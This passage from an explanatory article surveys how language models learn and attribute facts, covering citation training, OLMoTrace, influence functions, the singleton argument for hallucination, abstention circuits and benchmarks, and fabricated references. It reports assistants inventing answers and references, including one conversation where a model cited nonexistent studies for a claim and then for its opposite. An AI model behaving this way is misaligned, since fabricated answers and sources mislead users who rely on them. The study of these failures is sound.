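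Placing a document's identifier only once, at the start or end, worked badly. When the identifier came at the end, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole document, but the test gave it only a single fact. Having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier was one remedy, but it makes every answer longer. Repeating the identifier after each sentence added about 80% more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the facts in other documents, rather than in reordered copies, improved its answers but not its citations.

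Learning where facts came from is harder with real documents. Huang's team used 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents written after the model's original training. Adding titles to this text barely helped. In their alternative, "active indexing", another language model writes extra training material. Some of it consists of questions about what a named document says, which teach the model to recall facts from a title. The rest consists of questions that draw on several documents, with titles attached to the answers, so that the model also learns to get from a fact to its title.

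The table gives the percentage of correct citations for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Extra training on the documents | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Written questions, title to fact | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
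| Written questions, fact to title | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both kinds of question | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two groups, the citation had to name the exact document the question came from, so citing another paper that supported the answer equally well counted as a mistake.

Repeating the title after each fact had worked for Khalifa's group, but it barely helped on scientific papers. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigid sentences in the earlier test, since real documents spread a fact over several sentences and phrase it in many ways. Training models to go from fact to title also helped more than training them to go from title to fact, which fits the finding about word order.

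In a separate test on the fictional documents, giving the model many more passes through the same text with titles helped it recognize documents but not cite them. When shown a whole document, it named the title correctly 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tasks.

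Even with active indexing, about two-thirds of the citations to scientific papers were wrong by the exact-match standard. The method also added 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the length of the original text. At the same ratio, a developer would need about 32 trillion extra tokens to cover the training text of OLMo 2. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by covering only sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. That is sensible, but it would leave out the town forums and small archives where facts with few records are often found.

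A correct citation from such a model may still not name the document the model learned the fact from. In the test with made-up people, each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model learned it from. Facts on Wikipedia appear in many other places, so a model may have learned one from a news site years before a developer trained it to cite the Wikipedia title.

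### Searching the training text for matches

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and trace its answers from outside. *NanoKnow* (2026) notes that it is still an open research question where in the training data a model learned a given fact. These methods therefore give only partial evidence.

OLMoTrace searches the training text for exact wording from a model's answer. Its index lists every position in that text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so the program can find the longest match for any phrase without reading through trillions of tokens. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Liu and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458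 tokens, and the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

A human expert rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. Before some later tuning, the top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. So the tool tends to find pages on roughly the right topic, and a user can open one to check whether it supports the claim.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Ordinary facts have the same problem. A model trained on "the cinema closed in 1962" may write "the town lost its picture house in the early sixties", and the search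 would not lead back to the article.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how the model's answer would change if a given text had counted slightly more in training. The most direct way to find out would be to retrain the model with an extra copy of the text, but that costs far too much to repeat for each document. Grosse's team use this approximation:

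I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Here z is a training text, θ* is the finished weights, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient from ordinary training, and with the minus sign it gives the direction in which an extra copy of z would push the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training texts curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that would worsen the model's predictions on the other texts. ∇f(θ*) shows how the answer's probability responds to each weight. A positive result means that more of z would make the answer more likely.

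Grosse and colleagues applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. On their scale, a text with an influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted from the largest model, no text scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If an answer starts with one chance in a thousand, making it nearly certain takes a total influence of about 6.9, or 69 texts that score 0.1 each. Influence was still very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. The researchers could search only part of the training data, so they probably missed some texts with more influence.

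Chang's group searched all 365 million passages their model had trained on. They reduced the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers and ranked the passages by cosine similarity to the gradient of the answer. The compressed index still took up 87 terabytes. They then compared the ranking with an ordinary BM25 search of the same passages.

| Measure | BM25 search | Influence ranking |
|---|---|---|
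| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one extra training step on a top-ten passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

The word search is better for finding a page that states the fact, and it doesn't require access to the model.

Many of the influential passages were related to the answer but didn't state it. For facts that came up 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% shared at least part of a name with it. When the model had to give a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which is a good reason to guess Dutch. Other passages were unrelated to the fact. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues also examined 1,592 wrong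 answers. For 28.5% of them, they found a passage supporting the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key placed it in Australia, but both countries have one.

Influence scores reflect what a text would add to the finished model, so a page that states a common fact can score low even if pages like it taught the model the fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed texts or changed their weight in training. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), earlier work suggests that the scores mostly follow the surface structure of a text and are poor at recovering facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a word-search method, beats gradient-based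 methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to plant the facts. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) gave nine models further training on invented encyclopaedia pages, so the researchers knew which page supported each answer. The best existing search method put that page in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A program the researchers trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time, but still missed almost half of the pages.

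### Closed training data and unrecorded facts

Most people use models whose training text is secret. The company that trained such a model could run OLMoTrace on that text and show users the matches, but outsiders could not. They can search the web for the model's wording and may find a page that supports its claim, but this doesn't show that the page was in the training text.

Influence estimates need the model's weights as well as the documents. If a developer publishes the weights but not the training text, a newspaper could compute a score for one of its own articles. The score would estimate how adding the article to the training data would change the model, and it could be high even if the model had never trained on that article.

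A model trained to cite its training documents could give a document's title without its developer publishing the text. If the document is public, the user could look it up and check the claim, but would have to trust the developer that the model had trained on it. Asking an ordinary model where it learned something doesn't establish the source, because the internal state that Afendulev and colleagues linked to the model's source reports forms while it answers and contains no record of training.

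Opening the training data wouldn't help with an unrecorded fact either. Suppose a model's answer is that the villagers' bridge was moved after a flood, and this happens to be right. OLMoTrace might match "after a flood" to pages about other bridges. An influence method gives every text a score, so it always has a top result, which could be one of those same pages. That page might help explain the model's guess, as the professor's page did for the death in Addis Ababa, but it would contain no information about this bridge.

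The model trained to cite would produce the most misleading result. Khalifa's group made it give an identifier after every answer and restricted it to identifiers of real documents. This prevents fabricated references, but it also forces the model to cite a document for the bridge, and every document it could choose would be wrong. To avoid this, developers would have to let it answer without a citation and train it to recognise when to do so.

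## Why models answer when they have no record of a fact

Ordinary assistants don't have to cite a document and can say that they don't know, but they often make something up instead. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three popular assistants answered when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

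### How often a fact appears

Models are more likely to know facts that come up often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues used a program to identify the people, places and things named in training documents, then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of each quiz question and its answer. Accuracy rose with that count across several question sets and training datasets, and in models with up to 176 billion parameters. When they retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, it did worse on the questions those documents covered.

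They estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. Developers have since changed much more than size, and that estimate has held up less well than the link between frequency and accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the link in every model it examines whose training text is public. It also separates how often the text mentions a thing, such as New York City, from how often it uses a particular name for it, such as "the Big Apple". Accuracy rose with both counts. A villager who uses the local nickname for a bridge may therefore get a worse answer than a surveyor who uses the name on the map, even if the training text contains both names.

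How often a fact appears in the training text doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) compares what a model knew at points 20,000 training steps apart. The model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times in between, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. A model with 1 billion parameters was also more accurate when the text had explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Local writing often leaves such names out, as when a parish newsletter says "the bridge" because its readers know which one it means.

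Badhe and colleagues explain that when a model has learned a fact only weakly, it tends to follow common patterns instead and produce a statistically likely but false answer. For example, if asked when an obscure cinema closed, it might give a year in which many cinemas closed.

### The singleton argument

Rarity explains why a model lacks a fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why the model answers anyway. This reason applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, and it holds even if everything in the training text is true.

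The argument is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and "I don't know" replies, using birthdays as its example.

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are singletons, meaning the text gives that person's birthday only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being a singleton, in which case the other 9,999 don't contain that birthday. So one more statement drawn from the same kind of text has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. A model could memorise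 every singleton, since they are all in the training text. They matter because their number indicates how many birthdays the sample missed.

Nothing in a base model's training text favours one date over another for the people in the missing 20%, so a guess has one chance in 365 of being right. The model could output "I don't know", but it has learned to imitate text in which "She was born on" is nearly always followed by a date.

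Kalai and Vempala express this in terms of calibration, which here applies to the probabilities with which a model writes things rather than to the confidence it states. The pieces of information that a calibrated model writes with a given probability make up, on average, the same share of real text. Such a model gives dates about as often as real text does, including for people it has never seen. If those dates are spread evenly over the year, 364 in 365 are wrong. If 20% of the questions are about such people, the model would answer 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all the questions wrongly, even if it answered the other 80% perfectly.

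To show that no calibrated model could do much better, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half have random wrong dates. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For people the model has never seen, this works no better than tossing a coin. These people account for 20% of the test, so the classifier gets at least 10% of the whole test wrong on average. A theorem then connects the two kinds of error:

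err ≥ 2 × err_class − V/E − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's replies that are false, and err_class is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. V/E is the number of valid replies to a question divided by the number of false ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability of all replies that the model gives more than the threshold probability and those replies' share of real text. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small, because if there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the model's loss. Doubling the 10% gives 20%, which matches the estimate from the singletons.

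The full theorem allows for an unlucky sample of training text. With 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of singletons, E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N the number of training statements. With 10,000 statements, the third term is about 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million statements and the same share of singletons, that term falls to 0.015, and the guaranteed error rate is 18.0% less δ.

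The 2023 theorem has a smaller sampling term, 7/√N, which is 7 percentage points for 10,000 statements. But it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 points, so the theorem gives no guarantee either. It works better for facts like the sandwich, which have a vast number of false alternatives.

Both theorems assume that the training statements are true and come independently from one source. The later one also assumes that each fact has only one wording and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions don't hold. Dropping the assumption that facts are arbitrary should instead reduce errors, because real facts often come with clues. Chang's model, for example, apparently guessed from a man's name that he had died in Addis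 Ababa.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons and miscalibration relate to hallucination. They considered treating the bound as an exact equation, but its numbers varied too much with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore claim only a qualitative relationship, which can't be used to calculate a model's error rate from the number of singletons in its training text.

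Many facts may appear only once in the web text used to train a model. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers work hard to remove duplicate pages from this text, and that public meeting notes are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

### Giving up calibration

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would not hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated imitation of human writing. Later training moves assistants some way toward such a program. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that training and less so after it. However, most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores also reward guessing.

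Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent false statements. In their analysis, the expected share of false output depends on how often a model produces statements that were not in its training text, which they call its innovation rate. They assume that true statements are a tiny share of all possible ones, and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, and unseen statements make up 10% of a model's output, then at least 9.99% of its output is expected to be false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text would help only if it made the model produce fewer unseen statements. This reasoning applies to facts like birthdays but not to arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and correctly add numbers it has never seen together.

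### Facts outside the source

The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of a source a sample has missed. It can't count facts that the source would never contain. If the 10,000 birthday statements came from newspapers, a bigger sample of newspapers would turn up many of the missing birthdays, but not that of a woman whose family has mentioned it only to one another. Her birthday isn't part of the missing 20%, and the number of singletons would be the same whether there were one such person or a million. Even if every birthday in the sample appeared at least twice, so that the estimate fell to zero, a model trained on it still wouldn't know hers.

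Das and Srivastava acknowledge this limit in the framework they share with Kalai and Vempala, where a fact is any statement that the source of the documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia. If it said that the villagers had moved their bridge after a flood, that would count as a hallucination even though the story was true.

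Part of the argument still applies to oral facts. The training text doesn't help with the woman's birthday, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The question "Did the villagers move the bridge?" has only two answers, so a guess could easily be right and make the model look better informed than it is. But the theorem doesn't predict how often an assistant will guess about an oral fact rather than decline. That depends on its later training and on the mechanisms inside the model that lead it to answer.

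### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced part of that process by studying Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of thing. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could give correct details about them. Some features responded mainly to names the model knew and others to names it didn't, and the same features did so in all four categories.

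Changing the strength of these features while the model was running changed whether it answered. Strengthening a feature for known names made the model invent details about people it would normally have declined to discuss, and strengthening one for unknown names made it decline questions about famous people.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it replied that it didn't know. In their account, features that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, so the model answers. When the researchers artificially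 activated those familiarity features for Batkin, the model answered chess.

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the detail a user wants is not. The training text may mention a person often even if that detail appears once or not at all. The familiar name then suppresses the default refusal, and the model gives a likely-sounding guess. The Anthropic researchers suggest that this is why Haiku, when they asked it for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he hadn't written.

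Several assistants seem to have partial information about Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the papers on singletons. Kalai and colleagues asked three of them for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is close to the subject of the real one, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*. It also named the right university but got the year wrong. The other two models gave different wrong titles, universities and years. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Familiarity is a plausible explanation for these answers, but it hasn't been demonstrated because nobody traced the internal features behind them.

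If the explanation is right, a model should be more likely to invent a history for a bridge in York than for one in a village absent from its training data. It would also help explain why models without search almost never declined LOCALBENCH's non-numerical questions, since US county names are familiar to them even when a county's zoning consultant is not. The evidence is still narrow, because the Anthropic team studied only a few prompts in one model in detail and says its method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tries.

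### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models often answer a question even when their internal activity contains signs that it is unanswerable. The study covers ten models from five families, and each model has between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters.

The study used 1,000 questions from each of three existing collections. The first has open questions with no definitive answer. The second has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. The third has questions that require several documents to answer, and the unanswerable versions leave one of those documents out.

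Just before a model starts to reply, it has a score for every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues collected tokens that begin phrases such as "don't know" or "insufficient evidence" and subtracted the highest of their scores from the highest score among all other tokens:

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain.

Δ correctly predicted whether the model would answer (Δ ≥ 0) or abstain (Δ < 0) in 97.6% of cases.

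Averaged over all the models and collections, an answerable question had a higher Δ than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But Δ was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the model was about to answer when it shouldn't have.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that set Δ. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. The researchers gave every head and MLP a gate that could weaken its output. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. They labelled parts whose gates stayed open under pressure to close "commitment-promoting", and parts whose gates stayed closed under pressure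 to open "abstention-promoting". The two groups together made up about 5% of the parts in a typical model.

The parts that promoted answering were mostly in earlier layers. Even when a model abstained, Δ rose through the first 80% of its layers and fell sharply only after that. In this account, the push towards answering builds up first, and the push towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak to overcome it.

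Strengthening each group of parts up to threefold changed the models' behaviour as the labels would suggest.

| Parts strengthened | Unanswerable questions the models answered | Answerable questions the models declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

At ten times their normal strength, the parts that promote committing to an answer nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions. The parts that promote abstaining never eliminated answers to unanswerable questions, even at 1,000 times their normal strength.

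Removing parts gave less consistent results. Without the abstention-promoting parts, 17.1% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changed the other way, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting parts also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions changing to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the models also rely heavily on these parts to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Without them, Δ separated the two kinds much less well. The labels therefore describe the parts only roughly, and a developer couldn't stop a model from guessing just by removing the parts that push it to answer.

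Reading the parts' activity was more useful than removing them. The researchers trained a small program to decide from this activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% using only the sign of Δ. It also cut refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the models contained useful information about what they couldn't answer that their replies didn't reflect well.

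In both this account and Anthropic's, a tendency to abstain competes with a tendency to answer, and the model can hallucinate when it answers but should have abstained. The accounts differ on which tendency comes first. In Haiku, refusal is the default and a familiar name suppresses it, whereas in the ten smaller models the tendency to answer builds up first and refusal comes later as a correction. Both accounts could be true, because the teams studied different models and different kinds of question. Lindsey's group compared familiar and unfamiliar names, while Nguyen's group mostly used questions that nobody could answer from the material provided.

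Because of that choice of questions, it's unclear how far the results apply to unrecorded facts. The wording of a question about the distant future can show that nobody knows the answer. But "When did the villagers move the bridge?" looks like any other question about local history, and a model may have no signal that it can't answer. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, so their account doesn't cover a fact that is on one web page but the model failed to learn.

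### Testing whether models abstain

Other researchers test abstention by asking models questions and marking the replies. For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up names for animals, plants, medicines, businesses and events, and checked that the names didn't appear in databases or web searches. A model passes if it says that it doesn't know the name or that no such thing exists, and fails if it describes the invented thing as though it were real.

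HalluLens also tests models on real subjects from Wikipedia. This test is necessary because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the invented names. GPT-4o declined only about 4% of the questions about real subjects, and about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong.

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. A good reply abstains, for example by saying that nobody knows, pointing out the false premise or asking for the missing detail. Another language model judges whether each reply abstains. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before they answer made them abstain 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning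 but still gave a definite answer.

Reasoning fixes some errors. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, spelled the word out and counted correctly. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text. If training rewards a model for reaching an answer when reasoning helps, the model may also give answers when reasoning can't help. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

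In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, written from academic and industry sources. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. In the original paper, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

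Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon afterwards because it answered more questions correctly, not because it guessed less. It got a little over half of the questions right. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of abstaining, so about 40% of all its replies were wrong. These results are almost a year old, and developers have released several generations of models since.

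Like PhantomBench, these tests can't tell whether a model distinguishes something that doesn't exist from something that exists but is unrecorded.

| Test | What counts as a good abstention | Why it can't separate non-existent from unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| HalluLens, invented names | Not describing the thing as real, which includes denying that it exists | A real but unrecorded thing could pass the same checks as an invented one |
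| AbstentionBench | Saying that the question has no known answer, has a false premise or lacks details | It has no set of true facts that exist only in speech |
| AA-Omniscience | Any refusal, which scores better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one | Every question has a documented answer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Starting with a phrase such as "don't know" when the question is unanswerable | The questions lack a definitive answer or the necessary text |

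The gap matters most when a model denies that something exists. If a real village festival had never appeared in print or online, a model could tell a user "there is no such festival" and pass a test like HalluLens, even though anyone who has been to the festival would know the answer is false.

A fairer test would need facts that people can confirm without the web. Researchers could collect true stories from villagers about local bridges, choosing ones that survive only in speech or in undigitised parish papers, and ask the same villagers to invent others that sound as plausible. A model couldn't use its training text to tell the two sets apart, so it would pass if it answered that it had no record of either, and fail if it added details or denied a story.

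## How models write references from memory

The detail a model adds to a story is sometimes a reference, like the invented county history of the villagers' bridge. Fabricated references are easier to count than most hallucinations, because anyone can look up a title in a library catalogue or database. Researchers have done this many times, and the share of references they found to be fabricated ranges from about one in ten to nearly all. They disagree about how much of a reference has to be right, and they ask models for references in different ways.

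### How the parts fit together

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of grouping customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The paper doesn't exist, but at least two of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal come from real publications.

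GPT-4.1 writes a reference as it writes anything else, one token at a time, with no pointer to a document it could copy from. The probability of the whole reference is a product,

p(reference) = p(authors) × p(title | authors) × p(journal | authors, title) × …,

where the bar means "given". The names of two marketing researchers make a marketing title more likely, and that title makes a marketing journal more likely. Each part can suit the parts before it even though no single paper contains them all.

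The authors named in fabricated references are often real, prominent researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked at suspected fabrications in scientific papers. When a name matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Other names are generic. For example, a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited Alex Brown and James Wilson for an article in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, couldn't find the article in any major database.

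Invented titles often combine real ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". A model could have assembled it from the titles of two real papers, one about grid computing and the other about cloud computing. Models also invented surveys of narrow topics, which sound plausible because many topics have surveys.

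A reference that names a real journal or conference looks sound, and few readers know everything that journal or conference has published. Xu's team had to search the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference to rule out one paper supposedly presented there. The year is just as hard to judge by eye, since any year when researchers were working on the subject will look right.

Many references also include a DOI, a code that identifies a single document. A model can't work out most of a DOI's digits from the paper's subject, and one wrong character can lead nowhere or to a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, review earlier studies and report that titles are the most accurate part of a model's references and DOIs the least. In one medical study from 2024, only 16% to 20% of DOIs were correct. Users can quickly check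 a DOI by confirming that it leads to the work named.

### Reading lists and support for a claim

When a user asks for reading on a subject, the model can name any work it knows well. It has much less choice when the user asks it to back up something it has already stated, because the work must both exist and support that statement. The statement may have come from many texts or from a guess, so there may be no work that supports it.

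The 2024 forum post *Just because an LLM said it doesn't mean it's true* describes asking Claude 3 Haiku whether ready-made clothes had declined in quality. The model replied that "many studies" indicated they had. When the writer asked which ones, the model listed six. Three didn't exist, and only one of the other three seemed to contain what the model claimed. The writer then asked for evidence that clothes had improved, and the model supplied five studies for that too.

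One commenter pointed out that false references don't make the original claim false. A true fact stays true when reworded, but a reworded title no longer names a real work, so there is good reason to expect models to be better at facts than at references. Still, the list added no support for the claim, and a reader who trusted it would have become more confident without reason.

This was one conversation with a small model, and another commenter got more careful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger tests described below all use requests for papers on a subject, so they don't measure how often models fabricate references when a user wants support for a claim.

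### Citation counts and accurate recall

If models are more accurate about common facts than rare ones, they should also cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Outsiders can't count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used the paper's Google Scholar citation count as a proxy.

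For 81 references to real papers, Niimi measured the cosine similarity between the model's version and the correct one. It had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count, and the best-fitting line was

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

By this formula, a paper with 100 citations scores about 0.53 and one with 10,000 scores about 0.94. The scale is lenient, since even a reference with invented co-authors, venue and page numbers scored 0.80.

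Niimi also identifies two thresholds. An S-shaped curve fitted to the scores reaches its midpoint at about 90 citations, which Niimi takes as the point where the model starts to recall particular papers instead of composing plausible ones. At 1,248 citations and above, according to Niimi, the model recalls them almost word for word. But 1,248 is only the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references, and the model's references to some more-cited papers were worse. For one with 12,218 citations, it got the last author, year, venue and page numbers wrong.

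The study's comparison of more-cited and less-cited papers is also weaker than it looks. Niimi scored all 100 references from 0 (invented) to 2 (fully correct) and split them at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. These averages are consistent with the scoring only if they include the 17 invented papers, which presumably had no citations and so added 17 zeros to the less-cited group. Without them, that group's average would be about 1.09.

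Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors were steadily more accurate for papers with more citations. Journal names and full lists of co-authors were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, probably because a blog post about a paper usually gives only its title and first author. Accuracy on years showed no relation to citations, and Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was popular. The wrong years may also come from the prompt, which was for recent papers and contained a sample entry dated 2023. In all four of the errors that Niimi describes in detail, the model gave 2023 instead of the real year.

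Fame can also cause errors when two works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow was lead author on two highly cited papers with nearly the same title, from 2014 and 2020. GPT-4.1 listed his team under a third title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which uses the wording of a survey.

### An audit of ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three scholarly databases and gave each one a score,

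score = 60t + 20a + 20y,

where t, a and y run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the title, authors and year match a real record. A citation needed 80 points to count as real. By this standard, between 11.4% and 56.8% of a model's citations were fabricated.

"Fabricated" is too strong a word for many of the references counted as fabricated. A reference with the exact title of a real paper, half of its authors and the wrong year scores 60 + 10 + 0 = 70 and counts as fabricated. Naser also reports the rates with a pass mark of 65.

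| Model | Fabricated, pass mark 80 | Fabricated, pass mark 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

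Across all ten models, the lower pass mark cuts the rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The lower figure is probably closer to the share of works that don't exist, because a model with web search classified 71 of 75 citations scoring between 65 and 79 as genuine. The higher figure is more useful to someone who wants to paste references straight into a bibliography, because it also counts real papers with badly wrong details.

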